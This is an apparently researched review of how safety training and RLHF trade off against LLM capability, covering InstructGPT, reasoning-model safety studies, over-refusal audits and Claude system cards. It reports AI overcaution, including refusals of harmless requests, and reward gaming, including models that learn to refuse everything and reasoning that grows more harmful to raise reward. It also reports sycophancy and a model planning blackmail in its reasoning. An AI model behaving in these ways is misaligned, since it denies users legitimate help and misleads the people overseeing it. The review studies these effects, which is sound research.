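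The tests before and after training must also use the same settings. In *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs*, Latif, Dailey and colleagues (2026) switched written-out reasoning on and off in four Qwen3 models without changing their weights. The share of unsafe final answers was 1.7 to 9.1 percentage points higher with reasoning on. Someone who used different modes before and after training could mistake a shift like this for an effect of the training.

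Chance affects scores on the harder reasoning tests more than usual because these tests are short. AIME24 has only 30 competition mathematics problems, so a score of 40% from a single attempt has a standard error of about 9 points. GPQA-Diamond has 198 graduate-level science questions, and a score near 59% has a standard error of about 3.5 points. MATH500 has 500 problems, and a score of 92% has a standard error of a little over one point.

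### Prompts and model size

According to *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026), Askell, Bai and colleagues at Anthropic were the first to study the alignment tax, in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (2021). They placed a 4,600-word prompt containing 14 invented conversations with a helpful assistant before every input to models with between 13 million and 52 billion parameters. The prompt usually lowered small models' scores on language and coding tests but made little difference to large models' scores.

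The prompt did not change the weights, so the small models can't have lost any abilities. Askell and colleagues presume that the prompt confused them. A lower score can therefore reflect a change in how a model responds to its input rather than a loss of ability.

Bai and colleagues (2022) found that the effect of reinforcement learning from human feedback on Anthropic's models also depended on model size. The small models did worse on a wide range of tests after training. The models with 13 and 52 billion parameters did better on tests without worked examples in the prompt, and about as well as before on tests with them.

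### What PPO did to GPT-3

OpenAI's results with InstructGPT don't follow that pattern. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) fine-tuned GPT-3 on answers written by people. They then trained a reward model on people's rankings of outputs and used its scores as the reward for PPO, with a KL penalty. Labellers put helpfulness ahead of harmlessness during training, so any loss of general ability came mainly from training the model to follow instructions well.

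The table gives scores for the largest model, which has 175 billion parameters, when the prompt included worked examples. F1 and BLEU measure how closely the model's wording matches a reference answer or translation.

| Test | GPT-3 | After fine-tuning | After PPO | After PPO-ptx |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuADv2, reading comprehension (F1) | 69.8 | 65.9 | 52.0 | 69.9 |
| DROP, reading with arithmetic (F1) | 35.3 | 35.9 | 27.8 | 33.3 |
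| French to English (BLEU) | 39.9 | 35.1 | 26.6 | 36.8 |
| HellaSwag, choosing an ending (%) | 79.1 | 74.1 | 75.9 | 82.0 |
| RTE, judging what follows from a text (%) | 61.4 | 70.0 | 71.1 | 76.5 |

PPO caused most of the drop in reading comprehension and translation scores. The SQuADv2 score fell by 17.8 points, 14 of them during PPO. On HellaSwag, fine-tuning lowered the score and PPO recovered a little of the loss. Both stages raised the score on RTE.

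PPO lowered the largest model's scores the most on SQuADv2, DROP and translation, so size alone does not protect a model from these losses. On SQuADv2, scores fell by about 11 points for the 1.3-billion-parameter model, 10 for the 6-billion-parameter model and 18 for the largest.

Some of these losses may come from a change in style. If the model gives a correct three-word answer inside a twelve-word sentence, only a quarter of its words match the reference answer, and its F1 is 40 out of 100. Wordiness can't affect scores on HellaSwag and RTE, because the program takes whichever option the model gives the highest probability. PPO lowered the score on one of these by three points and raised it on the other by ten. This pattern suggests that PPO changed how the model phrased its answers, but it doesn't rule out a real loss of reading skill.

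### Why pretraining text worked and a stronger penalty did not

PPO-ptx, in the last column of the table, adds ordinary language modelling to the PPO objective. Training maximises

E[r(x,y) − β log(π(y|x)/π0(y|x))] + γ E[log π(z)]

where π0 is the fine-tuned model, the first average covers the policy's own responses, and the second covers passages z from GPT-3's pretraining data. A γ of 27.8 worked well for all three model sizes. It recovered the whole loss on SQuADv2 and most of the loss on DROP and translation, and labellers liked the resulting model about as much as the one trained with plain PPO.

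The recovery was weaker without worked examples. Fine-tuning on the human-written answers lowered the largest model's DROP score from 27.5 to 15.8. The score was 13.1 after PPO and 15.2 after PPO-ptx.

Ouyang and colleagues also tried a simpler remedy, a stronger KL penalty. They used the smallest model and measured divergence from GPT-3 itself. Even at 100 times the usual β, the declines in SQuADv2 and DROP scores remained, and the reward fell sharply. The penalty applies only to the training prompts, which came mostly from OpenAI's customers and probably require a narrower range of skills than pretraining text.

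Mixing in pretraining text doubled training time at the ratio OpenAI chose, and it brought back some of GPT-3's faults. On TruthfulQA, the smallest GPT-3 gave true answers to 31% of questions. Plain PPO raised this to 55%, but PPO-ptx left it at 30%. Web text repeats many of the misconceptions that the test covers, which may explain the difference. For the largest model, the scores were closer, at 75% with plain PPO and 71% with PPO-ptx.

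The mixture also did not stop the decline completely. When Ouyang and colleagues trained the smallest model for 512,000 episodes instead of 256,000, its scores on DROP and SQuADv2 started above GPT-3's and ended slightly below. The experiment is one of the few direct tests of training length under PPO, and its result held across three random seeds.

Later work found losses in the same areas. According to *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models*, Lin and colleagues found that reinforcement learning from human feedback made models worse at translation, reading comprehension and general question answering.

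### What InstructGPT gained in safety

The gain in safety was small and depended on the prompt. Ouyang and colleagues gave the models 5,000 openings from RealToxicityPrompts and scored the continuations with Perspective API. Without any added instruction, the average toxicity was 0.234 for the largest PPO-ptx model and 0.231 for GPT-3. When the prompt asked for polite and respectful text, the average was 0.196 for the PPO-ptx model and 0.233 for GPT-3. Human raters also found InstructGPT less toxic than GPT-3 with the respectful instruction and about equally toxic without it.

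Asking for offensive text had the opposite effect. The largest PPO-ptx model averaged 0.400, compared with 0.285 for GPT-3. The gap was wider at 6 billion parameters, 0.512 against 0.261. Training had made the models more obedient, which helped or hurt depending on the request. The models therefore lost some ability in reading and translation without becoming safer in general.

Raters judged the model that had only been fine-tuned to be the least toxic, but they also liked its text least and thought it continued the prompt worst. Ouyang and colleagues suspect that it wrote very short or degenerate responses.

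### Separating fine-tuning from reinforcement learning

In *More RLHF, More Trust?*, Li, Krishna and Lakkaraju (2024) tested models on five aspects of trustworthiness after each stage of training. They trained three Pythia models and Llama-7B, none with more than 7 billion parameters, on about 100,000 examples from Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data. They first trained each model to imitate the preferred responses, then trained one copy further with PPO and another with DPO.

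| Aspect | Overall change | Stage mainly responsible |
|---|---|---|
| Toxicity | Negligible | Small rise in fine-tuning, small fall afterwards |
| Agreement with stereotypes | From under 0.4 to over 0.8 | Fine-tuning |
| Failure to recognise wrongdoing | From 57% to 38% (PPO) or 40% (DPO) | Both |
| Accuracy on TruthfulQA | Down by a quarter | Fine-tuning |
| Leaks of private details | Up by 12% | PPO and DPO |

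Fine-tuning caused most of the loss in truthfulness and most of the increase in stereotyping. Comparing only the first and last models would have made reinforcement learning look responsible for both.

Li and colleagues trace the toxicity result to the data. Perspective rated 5.7% of the preferred responses as highly toxic, so imitating them taught the models some toxic language. It rated 8.6% of the rejected responses as highly toxic, so training on the comparison between the two then reduced toxicity.

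The apparent gain in ethics may come partly from a greater tendency to answer "yes". In the bias test, the model is asked whether it agrees with a stereotype, and "yes" counts as a failure. In the ethics test, it is asked whether each of 983 actions, all of them wrong, is against human morality, and "no" counts as a failure. A model that answered "yes" to everything would get the worst possible score on bias and a perfect score on ethics. Li and colleagues suggest that training made the models more inclined to agree with users. Adding harmless actions to the ethics test would show how much of the gain, if any, comes from this tendency.

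### Supervised safety training of reasoning models

Reasoning models can lose more on benchmarks because their scores depend on long chains of steps, which safety training may cut short. In *Safety Tax*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) measured this loss in three 32-billion-parameter models that other developers had trained to reason, starting from the same Qwen chat model. They fine-tuned each one for five passes on 1,000 harmful questions with safe answers.

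They compared two data sets. In DirectRefusal, every answer begins with the same thought, "I should not answer this question!", followed by a refusal. In SafeChain, the model reasons at length about the request before answering. The table gives results for s1.1-32B. The last column is the percentage of its answers to 1,000 questions from BeaverTails, a collection of harmful requests, that the collection's own classifier judged harmful.

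| Model | AIME24 | GPQA | MATH500 | Average | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, before reasoning training | 16.7 | 40.4 | 65.2 | 40.8 | 16.7 |
| s1.1-32B | 40.0 | 58.6 | 91.6 | 63.4 | 60.4 |
| After DirectRefusal | 13.3 | 35.4 | 48.8 | 32.5 | 0.8 |
| After SafeChain | 30.0 | 51.5 | 87.4 | 56.3 | 30.8 |

Training with DirectRefusal almost eliminated harmful answers but lowered reasoning accuracy by 30.9 points, leaving the model less accurate than the Qwen model it came from. Training with SafeChain halved the harmful answers and reduced accuracy by 7.1 points. The 43-point fall on MATH500 is too large to be chance, but the drop from 40% to 30% on AIME24 is a difference of only three questions and could be.

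The scores most likely collapsed because the model learned to stop reasoning at length. Every DirectRefusal example has the same one-sentence thought, and nothing in the data shows when longer reasoning is still appropriate. A model that carried this habit over to mathematics would fail hard problems that it could still solve with longer reasoning. The accuracy figures can't distinguish this from forgetting, or refusals from wrong answers. Short reasoning may not always be harmful. *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* cites a study by Zhang and colleagues in which shorter safety reasoning gave a better balance between safety and ability.

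On GPQA, DirectRefusal lowered the other two models' scores by about 15 points each. SafeChain's effects varied more:

- DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B lost only 1.0 point, and its harmful answers fell from 50.7% to 42.1%.
- LIMO-32B lost 8.1 points, and its harmful answers rose slightly, from 29.5% to 30.5%.

Huang and colleagues describe their findings as a trade-off between safety and reasoning, but LIMO lost ability without becoming safer. They suspect that DeepSeek's model lost little because another DeepSeek model had written the SafeChain answers, so the training text resembled its own output. This explanation is consistent with the evidence from *RL's Razor* that training a model on its own responses causes less forgetting.

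Reinforcement learning always trains on such responses. The *Safety Tax* experiments did not include reinforcement learning, and Huang and colleagues say their findings may not apply to it.

### Reinforcement learning on the same prompts

Jia, Baracaldo and Liu (2025), in *Beyond SFT*, compared supervised fine-tuning with reinforcement learning on two smaller reasoning models. They fine-tuned each model on three safety data sets. They also trained each by reinforcement learning on the prompts from one of these, STAR-1, a set of about 1,000 examples. Their algorithm, REINFORCE++, omits PPO's second network but keeps its limit on the size of updates and a KL penalty. The reward came from Skywork-Reward-V2, a general preference model, which scored both the reasoning and the final answer.

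The table's AIR-Bench column shows the share of risky requests that the model refused, as judged by GPT-4o, so higher is safer. The other columns show the percentage of correct answers.

| Model and training | AIR-Bench | GPQA | MATH500 | AIME24 | AIME25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B** | 0.26 | 49.2 | 92.0 | 46.3 | 30.5 |
| Supervised, R2D-R1 | 0.41 | 46.5 | 86.8 | 39.6 | 29.4 |
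| Supervised, SafeChain | 0.25 | 48.5 | 91.1 | 42.6 | 28.6 |
| Supervised, STAR-1 | 0.59 | 47.5 | 91.8 | 46.9 | 31.9 |
| Reinforcement learning | 0.66 | 49.7 | 92.3 | 49.5 | 32.1 |
| **Qwen3-8B** | 0.40 | 59.5 | 96.4 | 74.2 | 40.6 |
| Supervised, R2D-R1 | 0.43 | 51.8 | 91.7 | 60.1 | 36.0 |
| Supervised, SafeChain | 0.29 | 57.0 | 95.0 | 67.6 | 39.1 |
| Supervised, STAR-1 | 0.51 | 59.8 | 95.5 | 74.7 | 42.6 |
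| Reinforcement learning | 0.58 | 58.3 | 96.4 | 75.2 | 44.1 |

Reinforcement learning gave both models their highest safety scores and did not lower their average scores on the four reasoning tests. DeepSeek's model gained 1.4 points on average and Qwen3 gained 0.8. The only decline was on GPQA, where Qwen3 lost 1.2 points, or about two questions.

Jia and colleagues conclude that supervised safety training often harms reasoning. That holds for R2D-R1 and SafeChain, but fine-tuning on STAR-1 left DeepSeek's average unchanged and raised Qwen3's by about half a point. Only STAR-1 shares its prompts with the reinforcement-learning run, so it provides the fairest comparison of the two methods. Reinforcement learning scores 1.4 points higher than STAR-1 fine-tuning for DeepSeek and 0.4 higher for Qwen3, but the tests are so short that a second run could reverse either gap. The choice of data mattered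 far more than the choice of algorithm, since switching from R2D-R1 to STAR-1 changed Qwen3's average by 8 points.

Jia and colleagues also looked for a mechanism. They fed the same stretches of reasoning to the original and trained versions of DeepSeek's model and measured the uncertainty of each one's predictions, as entropy, after words such as "wait" and "alternatively". On AIME24, the average entropy was 3.12 for the original, 3.00 after reinforcement learning and 2.73 after fine-tuning on STAR-1. They interpret this as a sign that fine-tuning harms reasoning by restricting the search for solutions. But the fine-tuned model scored slightly higher on AIME24 than the original, so the lower entropy did no visible harm on that test.

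### Whether the two studies conflict

The two studies' experiments overlap only in supervised training on SafeChain, and those results agree, although the headline findings sound contradictory. On the three reasoning tests that both studies used, SafeChain training lowered scores by 7.1 points for s1.1-32B, 3.5 for Qwen3-8B and 1.8 for DeepSeek's 7-billion-parameter model. In both studies, the DeepSeek model lost about one point on GPQA.

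Differences in training strength could account for much of the remaining gap. Huang and colleagues used a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁵ and five passes over the data. Jia and colleagues used a tenth of that rate, and trained for only one pass on SafeChain and R2D-R1 because they had found that longer training substantially damaged reasoning. The higher rate and extra passes may therefore have caused some of the loss reported in *Safety Tax*.

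Jia and colleagues report a reinforcement-learning run of 500 episodes, but it is unclear how long that is. In InstructGPT an episode is one response, but some training software uses the word for a full pass through the prompts. With 1,000 prompts, the run could therefore have produced either 500 responses or at least 500,000. A very short run would naturally do little damage to general ability, though this one was long enough to raise DeepSeek's refusal rate on AIR-Bench from 26% to 66%.

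The rewards and the safety tests also limit what can be concluded. Skywork scores general quality as well as safety, which may have discouraged the empty refusals that DirectRefusal teaches. AIR-Bench counts any refusal of a risky request as safe, so it can't show whether the models also began to refuse harmless ones. DirectRefusal brought harmful answers down to almost nothing, whereas the safest model in *Beyond SFT* still failed to refuse about a third of AIR-Bench's requests. That experiment achieved a partial improvement in safety without a loss of general ability, but nobody has shown that a nearly complete improvement would also avoid one.

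### A less favourable result from late 2026

An independent test by Latif and colleagues at Cognizant's AI lab, from November 2026, had a worse outcome for reinforcement learning. They used GRPO with a KL penalty to make VibeThinker-3B, a small reasoning model, safer. The reward favoured refusals of harmful requests and helpful answers to harmless ones. It came from a Claude model that graded answers and visible reasoning from 1 to 5. Of the 1,000 training prompts, 800 were harmful.

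Accuracy on 200 mathematics problems fell from 93.0% to 88.0%, while the share of unsafe responses barely changed, from 15.4% to 15.2%. The 95% interval for this change runs from a fall of 1.9 points to a rise of 1.6. As with LIMO and SafeChain, the model seems to have lost ability without becoming safer.

This result comes from one run with one random seed, and the loss is ten problems. If the two scores were independent, the difference would be about 1.7 standard errors, which is suggestive but not conclusive. The safety measurements were also noisy. Latif and colleagues repeated the test twice with the model always choosing its most probable next word, and GRPO appeared to raise the unsafe rate by 3.0 points in one repeat and lower it by 5.5 points in the other.

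The training set-up may explain the lack of a safety gain. During training, every prompt included an instruction to refuse harmful requests, but the researchers removed it for the final test. The model may have learned to behave safely only when the instruction was present. With the same set-up, another method, based on random changes to the weights, reduced unsafe responses to 9.9% and kept accuracy at 92.5%. But it generated 90,000 training responses, compared with 19,200 for GRPO, so the experiment doesn't show that GRPO is a worse algorithm.

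This result, compared with that of *Beyond SFT*, shows that reinforcement learning does not always keep the loss of general ability small. The two experiments use different models, rewards, prompts and algorithms, and neither paper varies these one at a time.

### The reverse case: training for ability and testing for safety

If reinforcement learning changes little besides what it rewards, using it to train a model on mathematics should not make the model less safe. Cho, Song and colleagues at Amazon tested this in *Breaking the Safety-Capability Tradeoff* with models trained on problems whose answers a program can check. Averaged over several models and five sets of harmful requests, reinforcement learning lowered the rate of harmful responses by 3 points, while supervised training on worked solutions raised it by 25.

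They also offer a theory. Suppose a response follows one of several paths, and path r has a chance g(r) of being correct and s(r) of being safe. As in the standard solution for KL-penalised training, the optimal policy multiplies each path's probability by w(r) = exp(g(r)/β) and rescales. The average safety then changes by

Cov(s, w) / E[w]

with both quantities calculated under the original model. If safety and correctness are independent, the covariance is zero and safety stays the same.

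For example, suppose half the paths are correct and training moves all the probability onto them. If 90% of correct paths and 90% of incorrect ones are safe, the safety rate stays at 90%. If 80% of the correct paths and all the incorrect ones are safe, the rate falls from 90% to 80%.

On a harmful request, a mathematics checker gives every response the same reward of zero, so independence holds automatically. But, like Chen, Shen and colleagues' theorem, the theory leaves out interference between different kinds of prompt. Cho and colleagues also show that, without independence, safety can change by at most the square root of the chi-squared divergence between the two policies. In the example, that divergence is 1, so the limit is 100 points, which excludes no possible result.

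The models differ in an important way that the averages don't show. The table shows the percentage of responses to 1,000 BeaverTails prompts that the HarmBench classifier judged harmful, and accuracy on MATH500.

| Starting model | Training on mathematics | Harmful, before and after | MATH500, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | Reinforcement learning | 26.1 → 28.2 | 64.6 → 78.2 |
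| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Reinforcement learning | 62.6 → 52.6 | 63.6 → 80.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Reinforcement learning | 14.3 → 17.1 | 77.2 → 76.2 |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | Reinforcement learning | 9.9 → 15.7 | 81.6 → 82.2 |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | Supervised (OpenThinker) | 9.9 → 27.5 | 81.6 → 93.2 |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | Supervised (s1.1) | 9.9 → 50.3 | 81.6 → 91.6 |

The overall improvement in safety came largely from Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which started out very unsafe. The other three reinforcement-learning runs in the table ended with slightly more harmful responses. The rise of 5.8 points for the 32-billion-parameter model is nearly four standard errors, though its results on the four smaller sets of requests hardly changed.

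The comparison with supervised training is also uneven. The two supervised models gained 10 points or more on MATH500, while reinforcement learning changed the instruction-tuned models' scores by a point or less. Models that learned so little were unlikely to lose their safety. The reinforcement learning runs with large gains in mathematics started from pretrained models, which had little safe behaviour to lose.

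Latif and colleagues provide some independent support from OLMo 3, an open 7-billion-parameter model whose developers published versions trained by reinforcement learning on different tasks. After training on mathematics, the rate of unsafe answers fell from 39.0% to 35.1% on one benchmark but rose from 35.4% to 39.2% on another. On the first benchmark, training on code lowered the rate to 25.7%, while training on general tasks raised it to 55.7%. The effect on safety therefore depends on the task and its reward, even within one family of models.

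These results make it more plausible that reinforcement learning for safety can preserve mathematical ability. They are not direct evidence, because a mathematics checker makes far fewer mistakes than most safety scorers and never rewards a refusal.

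## Unnecessary refusals in trained and deployed models

Safety training can make a model less useful without reducing its knowledge or skill, because the model may decline harmless requests that resemble harmful ones. Reinforcement learning can easily cause this over-refusal, since a refusal almost never contains harmful text and so gets a high safety score on any prompt. It did so in Chen, Zhang and colleagues' plain GRPO run.

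### Why refusing earns a high reward

Suppose a developer trains a model only on requests for harmful help, scoring each refusal 1 and each harmful answer 0. A model that refuses every request earns the maximum score, and so does one that refuses only harmful requests, because the training set contains no harmless ones. Refusing everything is easier to learn because the model doesn't have to judge the request.

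Adding harmless prompts doesn't help if the reward still measures only safety. If a classifier passes every refusal but wrongly flags 2% of ordinary answers, refusing a harmless prompt scores 1 and answering it scores 0.98 on average. This is the same small advantage that bland text had in the earlier worked example.

The developer therefore has to reward useful answers too. Let q be the probability that a prompt with a given wording is harmful. Refusing a harmful prompt earns 1, answering a harmless one earns h, and either mistake earns 0. On average, refusing earns q and answering earns (1 − q)h, so the best policy refuses when

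q > h/(1 + h)

In an invented example, a model receives 1,000 prompts. Of these, 600 are ordinary and harmless, and 100 are plainly harmful. Another 200 sound risky, of which 20 are harmful, and the remaining 100 are ambiguous, of which 40 are harmful. The model can recognise these four groups but can't tell the prompts within a group apart.

| h | Threshold for q | Groups refused | Harmless prompts refused | Harmful prompts answered |
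|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | All | 840 of 840 | 0 of 160 |
| 0.1 | 0.09 | Risky-sounding, ambiguous, harmful | 240 of 840 | 0 of 160 |
| 0.5 | 0.33 | Ambiguous, harmful | 60 of 840 | 20 of 160 |
| 1 | 0.50 | Harmful | 0 of 840 | 60 of 160 |

With no helpfulness reward (h = 0), answering ordinary prompts earns no more than refusing them, so refusing everything is optimal. A reward of only 0.1 makes the model answer all 600 ordinary prompts. Larger rewards prevent more mistaken refusals, but they also lead the model to answer more harmful prompts.

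The mix of training prompts also moves the optimum. Doubling the number of harmless prompts in every group halves the odds that a prompt is harmful, which has the same effect as doubling h. Training on mostly harmful prompts, as Latif and colleagues did (80%), therefore favours refusal unless the reward for helpful answers is large enough to compensate.

### Tests for over-refusal

General benchmarks can easily miss unnecessary refusals that might annoy nurses, chemists and security engineers every day. Suppose one MMLU question in 200 sounds dangerous, and safety training makes a model refuse a fifth of those. Its score would fall by at most 0.1 percentage points, well below the standard error of about 0.4.

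XSTest has 250 safe prompts and 200 unsafe ones that resemble them, so a model can't do well by reacting to single words. When asked how to kill a Python process, Llama-2 refused to help harm "any living being, including a Python process" and added that killing a process without authorisation could be illegal. *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff* (Al Hasan and Biswas, 2026) quotes this reply as an example of a model reacting to the surface wording of a request.

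OR-Bench is much larger, with about 80,000 harmless prompts that resemble unsafe instructions, plus several hundred toxic prompts. Its prompts rely less on alarming words and more on sensitive subjects. Llama-3-8B declined one request for help with a website for debatable content and free speech, and offered to help with something else.

### An audit of 21 open models

In May 2026, Al Hasan and Biswas used both tests to measure how often 21 open-weight models refused harmless prompts and how often they gave harmful answers to toxic ones. They added ToxiGen and BOLD, which contain prompts about different groups of people. The models generated about 7.1 million responses. Two of the models, Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen-2.5-32B, classified every response, including their own, as refusal, safe compliance or unsafe compliance. The table gives some of the results in percent.

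| Model | OR-Bench, harmless prompts refused | OR-Bench, toxic prompts answered harmfully | XSTest, harmless prompts refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airavata-7B | 40.7 | 11.7 | 1.6 |
| Llama-2-7B | 10.4 | 0.0 | 9.8 |
| Llama-3-8B | 11.1 | 0.3 | 4.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 3.7 | 0.5 | 3.8 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.3 | 4.4 | 0.7 |
| Teuken-7B | 4.6 | 9.0 | 11.1 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.0 | 13.8 | 0.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 0.3 | 29.7 | 0.0 |
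| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.4 |

Across all the models, the correlation between the two OR-Bench rates was −0.03. Al Hasan and Biswas conclude that a model's refusal rate is essentially no help in predicting how it handles harmful requests. But this result depends heavily on Airavata, an Indian model that did badly on both measures. Without it, the published figures give a correlation of about −0.4. With so few models, this could be chance, but it is consistent with a modest trade-off.

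The audit provides firmer evidence that a model can avoid both kinds of error. Ten models gave harmful answers to fewer than 1% of OR-Bench's toxic prompts, and their refusal rates on harmless prompts ranged from 0.2% to 11.1%. The three Qwen-2.5 models each refused less than 1% of the harmless prompts. Most of the refusals by Llama-2 and Llama-3 were therefore not necessary for safety, at least on these prompts. However, the prompts do not include the elaborate disguises that attackers use, and a model that rarely refuses might handle disguised requests worse.

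The XSTest rates are probably too low. They are all multiples of 1/450, which suggests that Al Hasan and Biswas divided the refusals by all 450 prompts instead of the 250 safe ones. If so, Llama-3-8B refused 7.6% of the safe prompts and Llama-2-7B refused 17.6%. This correction would not change the ranking of the models on XSTest, but that ranking differs a great deal from the one on OR-Bench. Airavata, for example, has one of the lower refusal rates on XSTest and by far the highest on OR-Bench.

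Al Hasan and Biswas also argue that refusal habits are stable within a model family, and infer that training after pretraining shapes them more than architecture does. Their tests of this pattern did not reach the usual significance threshold, with p-values of 0.07 for refusals and 0.14 for harmful answers. The OR-Bench figures for Llama don't look stable, since refusals fell from 10.4% in Llama-2-7B to 0.3% in Llama-3.3-70B, while harmful answers rose from none to 4.4%.

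Some refusals resemble the classifier errors that detoxification can pass on to language models. Llama-3.1-8B refused 16.3% of harmless prompts that mentioned Jewish people and 11.5% of those that mentioned Latinos, compared with 8.6% of harmless ToxiGen prompts overall. Llama-3-8B refused to respond to a user who wrote that they were proud to be Jewish, on the grounds that a reply might seem discriminatory. Protection from abuse also varied by group, and Airavata produced harmful text for 9.0% of prompts attacking people with mental disabilities, the highest rate for any group in the audit.

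The two judges' over-refusal rates had a correlation of 0.99, but their rates of harmful answers had a correlation of only 0.36. Llama-3.1-8B's rate of harmful answers on ToxiGen was 0.11% according to the Llama judge and 1.12% according to the Qwen judge. One of the researchers read 50 XSTest responses and agreed with the Llama judge on 47 and the Qwen judge on 41. The paper describes all 50 as cases where the judges disagreed, but the judges must have given the same label in at least 38 of them for both figures to be right, so this check doesn't show which judge handles the hard cases better.

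Noise in the harmfulness ratings would also push the correlation between the two kinds of error towards zero, which is another reason to doubt that the errors are unrelated. Because the models differ in size, data and training method, the audit can't show how much of any model's over-refusal came from reinforcement learning.

### Rewarding safe answers instead of refusals

In the worked example, changing h only exchanges one mistake for the other. A developer can do better by giving the model a third option, a response that helps an honest user but is of little use to a malicious one.

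OpenAI adopted this approach for GPT-5 in August 2025 and called it safe-completions. Its earlier models had learned to judge the user's intent and either comply fully or refuse. That works for plainly malicious requests, but it works poorly for dual-use subjects such as biology and computer security, where the same question can come from a student or an attacker. A general answer may be safe to give both, while detailed instructions could help the attacker.

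The new reward scores the response. More severe safety violations receive larger penalties, and safe responses earn more the more helpful they are. In an invented example, a user asks how a certain poison affects the body. A bare refusal earns 0.1, an explanation of the symptoms and treatment earns 0.7, and an answer that adds production steps earns −1. The explanation without production steps earns the most whatever the user's intent, so the model doesn't need to infer it. A refusal can still be the best response if every useful answer would be dangerous.

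OpenAI tested the method in a controlled experiment and by comparing GPT-5 with o3, an earlier reasoning model that had learned to refuse. In both tests, the models trained with the method were safer, especially on dual-use prompts, and substantially more helpful, and their remaining failures were less severe. The controlled experiment is better evidence about the reward, because GPT-5 differs from o3 in many other ways. The results also show that a model can become safer without refusing more, which is impossible under the threshold rule in the worked example.

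However, the approach requires a more accurate safety scorer, because a partial answer to a dangerous question, unlike a refusal, is safe only if the scorer can identify which details would help an attacker. If the scorer underestimates the danger of a detail, training encourages the model to include it.

### Training the reasoning to explore

Another way to reduce both errors is to make the model better at telling harmful prompts from harmless ones. *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards* (Kim and Kumar, 2026) argues that reasoning before the answer, which ought to help, often serves as a "rubber stamp" for a decision already made. Kim and Kumar gave 1,000 harmful prompts to four open reasoning models, which seldom considered how to carry out the request. When the models did, their final answers also tended to become more harmful.

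Kim and Kumar therefore trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model, SEAR, to explore the harmful reading of a request and then return to a safe answer. On a harmful prompt, the model writes reasoning z and an answer y, and training maximises

r_h(z) + r_s(y)

Both terms come from OpenAI's Moderation API, which scores text in several categories of harm. The answer reward r_s is 1 minus the highest category score. The reasoning reward r_h is the highest score, capped at 0.3 so the model gains nothing from extreme content. On a harmless prompt, the reward is the average of a general reward model's score and a GPT-5-mini judge's score for helpfulness. Kim and Kumar included these prompts to keep the model from collapsing into strict refusals.

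The first version of the training gave every token in a response the sum of two rewards, one for safe answers and one for harmful reasoning. Answer safety soon reached its ceiling, so training could raise the total only by making the reasoning more harmful. This happened on harmless prompts too, and the answers to those prompts became less helpful. Dropping responses whose answers were already fully safe made the reasoning less harmful than intended, because safe reasoning and safe answers tended to occur together in the starting model.

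The final version applies r_h only to the reasoning tokens and r_s only to the answer tokens. It calculates GRPO advantages separately for each, so training can make a response's answer more likely and its reasoning less likely. With this version, answers stayed safe while the reasoning became moderately more harmful.

Kim and Kumar measured safety as the share of attacks on HarmBench prompts that the model withstood. They measured compliance as the share of harmless but alarming prompts, taken from XSTest and two other collections, that the model did not refuse. They combined the two shares in a quadratic mean, the square root of the average of their squares.

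| Model | Combined safety and compliance |
|---|---|
| Reward for answer safety only | 0.892 |
| Both rewards, summed over the response | 0.910 |
| SEAR | 0.930 |
| TARS-7B, an earlier and larger safety-trained model | 0.909 |

SEAR scored highest, but a quadratic mean is a poor choice for detecting over-refusal because it scores uneven results higher than even ones with the same average. A model that refused everything, and so withstood every attack, would score 0.71, slightly more than a model with 70% on both safety and compliance. SEAR's 0.930 could mean 93% on each, or perfect safety with 85% compliance. Each trained version in the comparison is also a single model, made by averaging the weights of four runs, so gaps of 0.02 may be partly due to chance.

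SEAR also resisted attacks that insert harmful text at the start of the model's reasoning. On two sets of harmful prompts, its answers had average safety scores of 0.90 and 0.82, compared with 0.87 and 0.77 for the model trained on answer safety alone. If a chatbot trained this way shows its reasoning, however, a reader could find a usable harmful plan there even when the chatbot refuses. In one of the paper's examples, SEAR plans the steps of blackmailing someone before it refuses.

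### Refusals by deployed models

Anthropic publishes a system card, a report of safety and capability tests, with each major Claude model. In late 2025, Claude Opus 4.5 refused 0.23% of the harmless requests in the company's tests, compared with 0.13% for Opus 4.1 and 0.05% for Sonnet 4.5. Most of the harmless requests that Opus 4.5 refused concerned chemical weapons, computer security or human trafficking, and its refusal rate was higher when it reasoned at length before answering.

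Anthropic reports that over-refusal has remained low in its 2026 models. It found very low rates for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share one underlying model. It also reports that Opus 5, released in July, has one of the lowest rates of any recent model and consistently responds harmlessly to harmful requests.

Several other cards describe something closer to a trade-off:

- In tests of coding tasks related to computer security, Anthropic found that Sonnet 5 refused malicious requests much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6 but also refused more harmless ones.
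- According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, the model seldom refused harmless requests about sensitive topics. However, it responded badly to single harmful requests somewhat more often than other recent Claude models.
- Opus 5.5 also seldom refused harmless requests, according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for that model. When it worked as an agent, it helped with harmless and dual-use security tasks more often than any other model in the comparison, and it refused malicious tasks least often.

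These comparisons don't isolate the effect of safety training, because each new model also differs in data and ability. But the pattern is what the threshold rule predicts when a developer moves the threshold without making the model much better at recognising harmful requests.

### Blocks by added classifiers

The model learned the refusals above in training. A user may also get no answer because a separate classifier, which reads the conversation, has stopped the response or passed the request to another model. The classifier does not change the main model's weights, so this is not an effect of reinforcement learning, although the user may not notice the difference.

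Fable 5 has classifiers of this kind for biology and computer security. When they flag a request, a weaker model, Opus 4.8, can answer it instead. Anthropic reports that this happened in under 5% of sessions, but it could still heavily burden a few professions. If one session in 20 concerned biology or security, a rate just under 5% could mean that the classifiers interrupted nearly all of those sessions.

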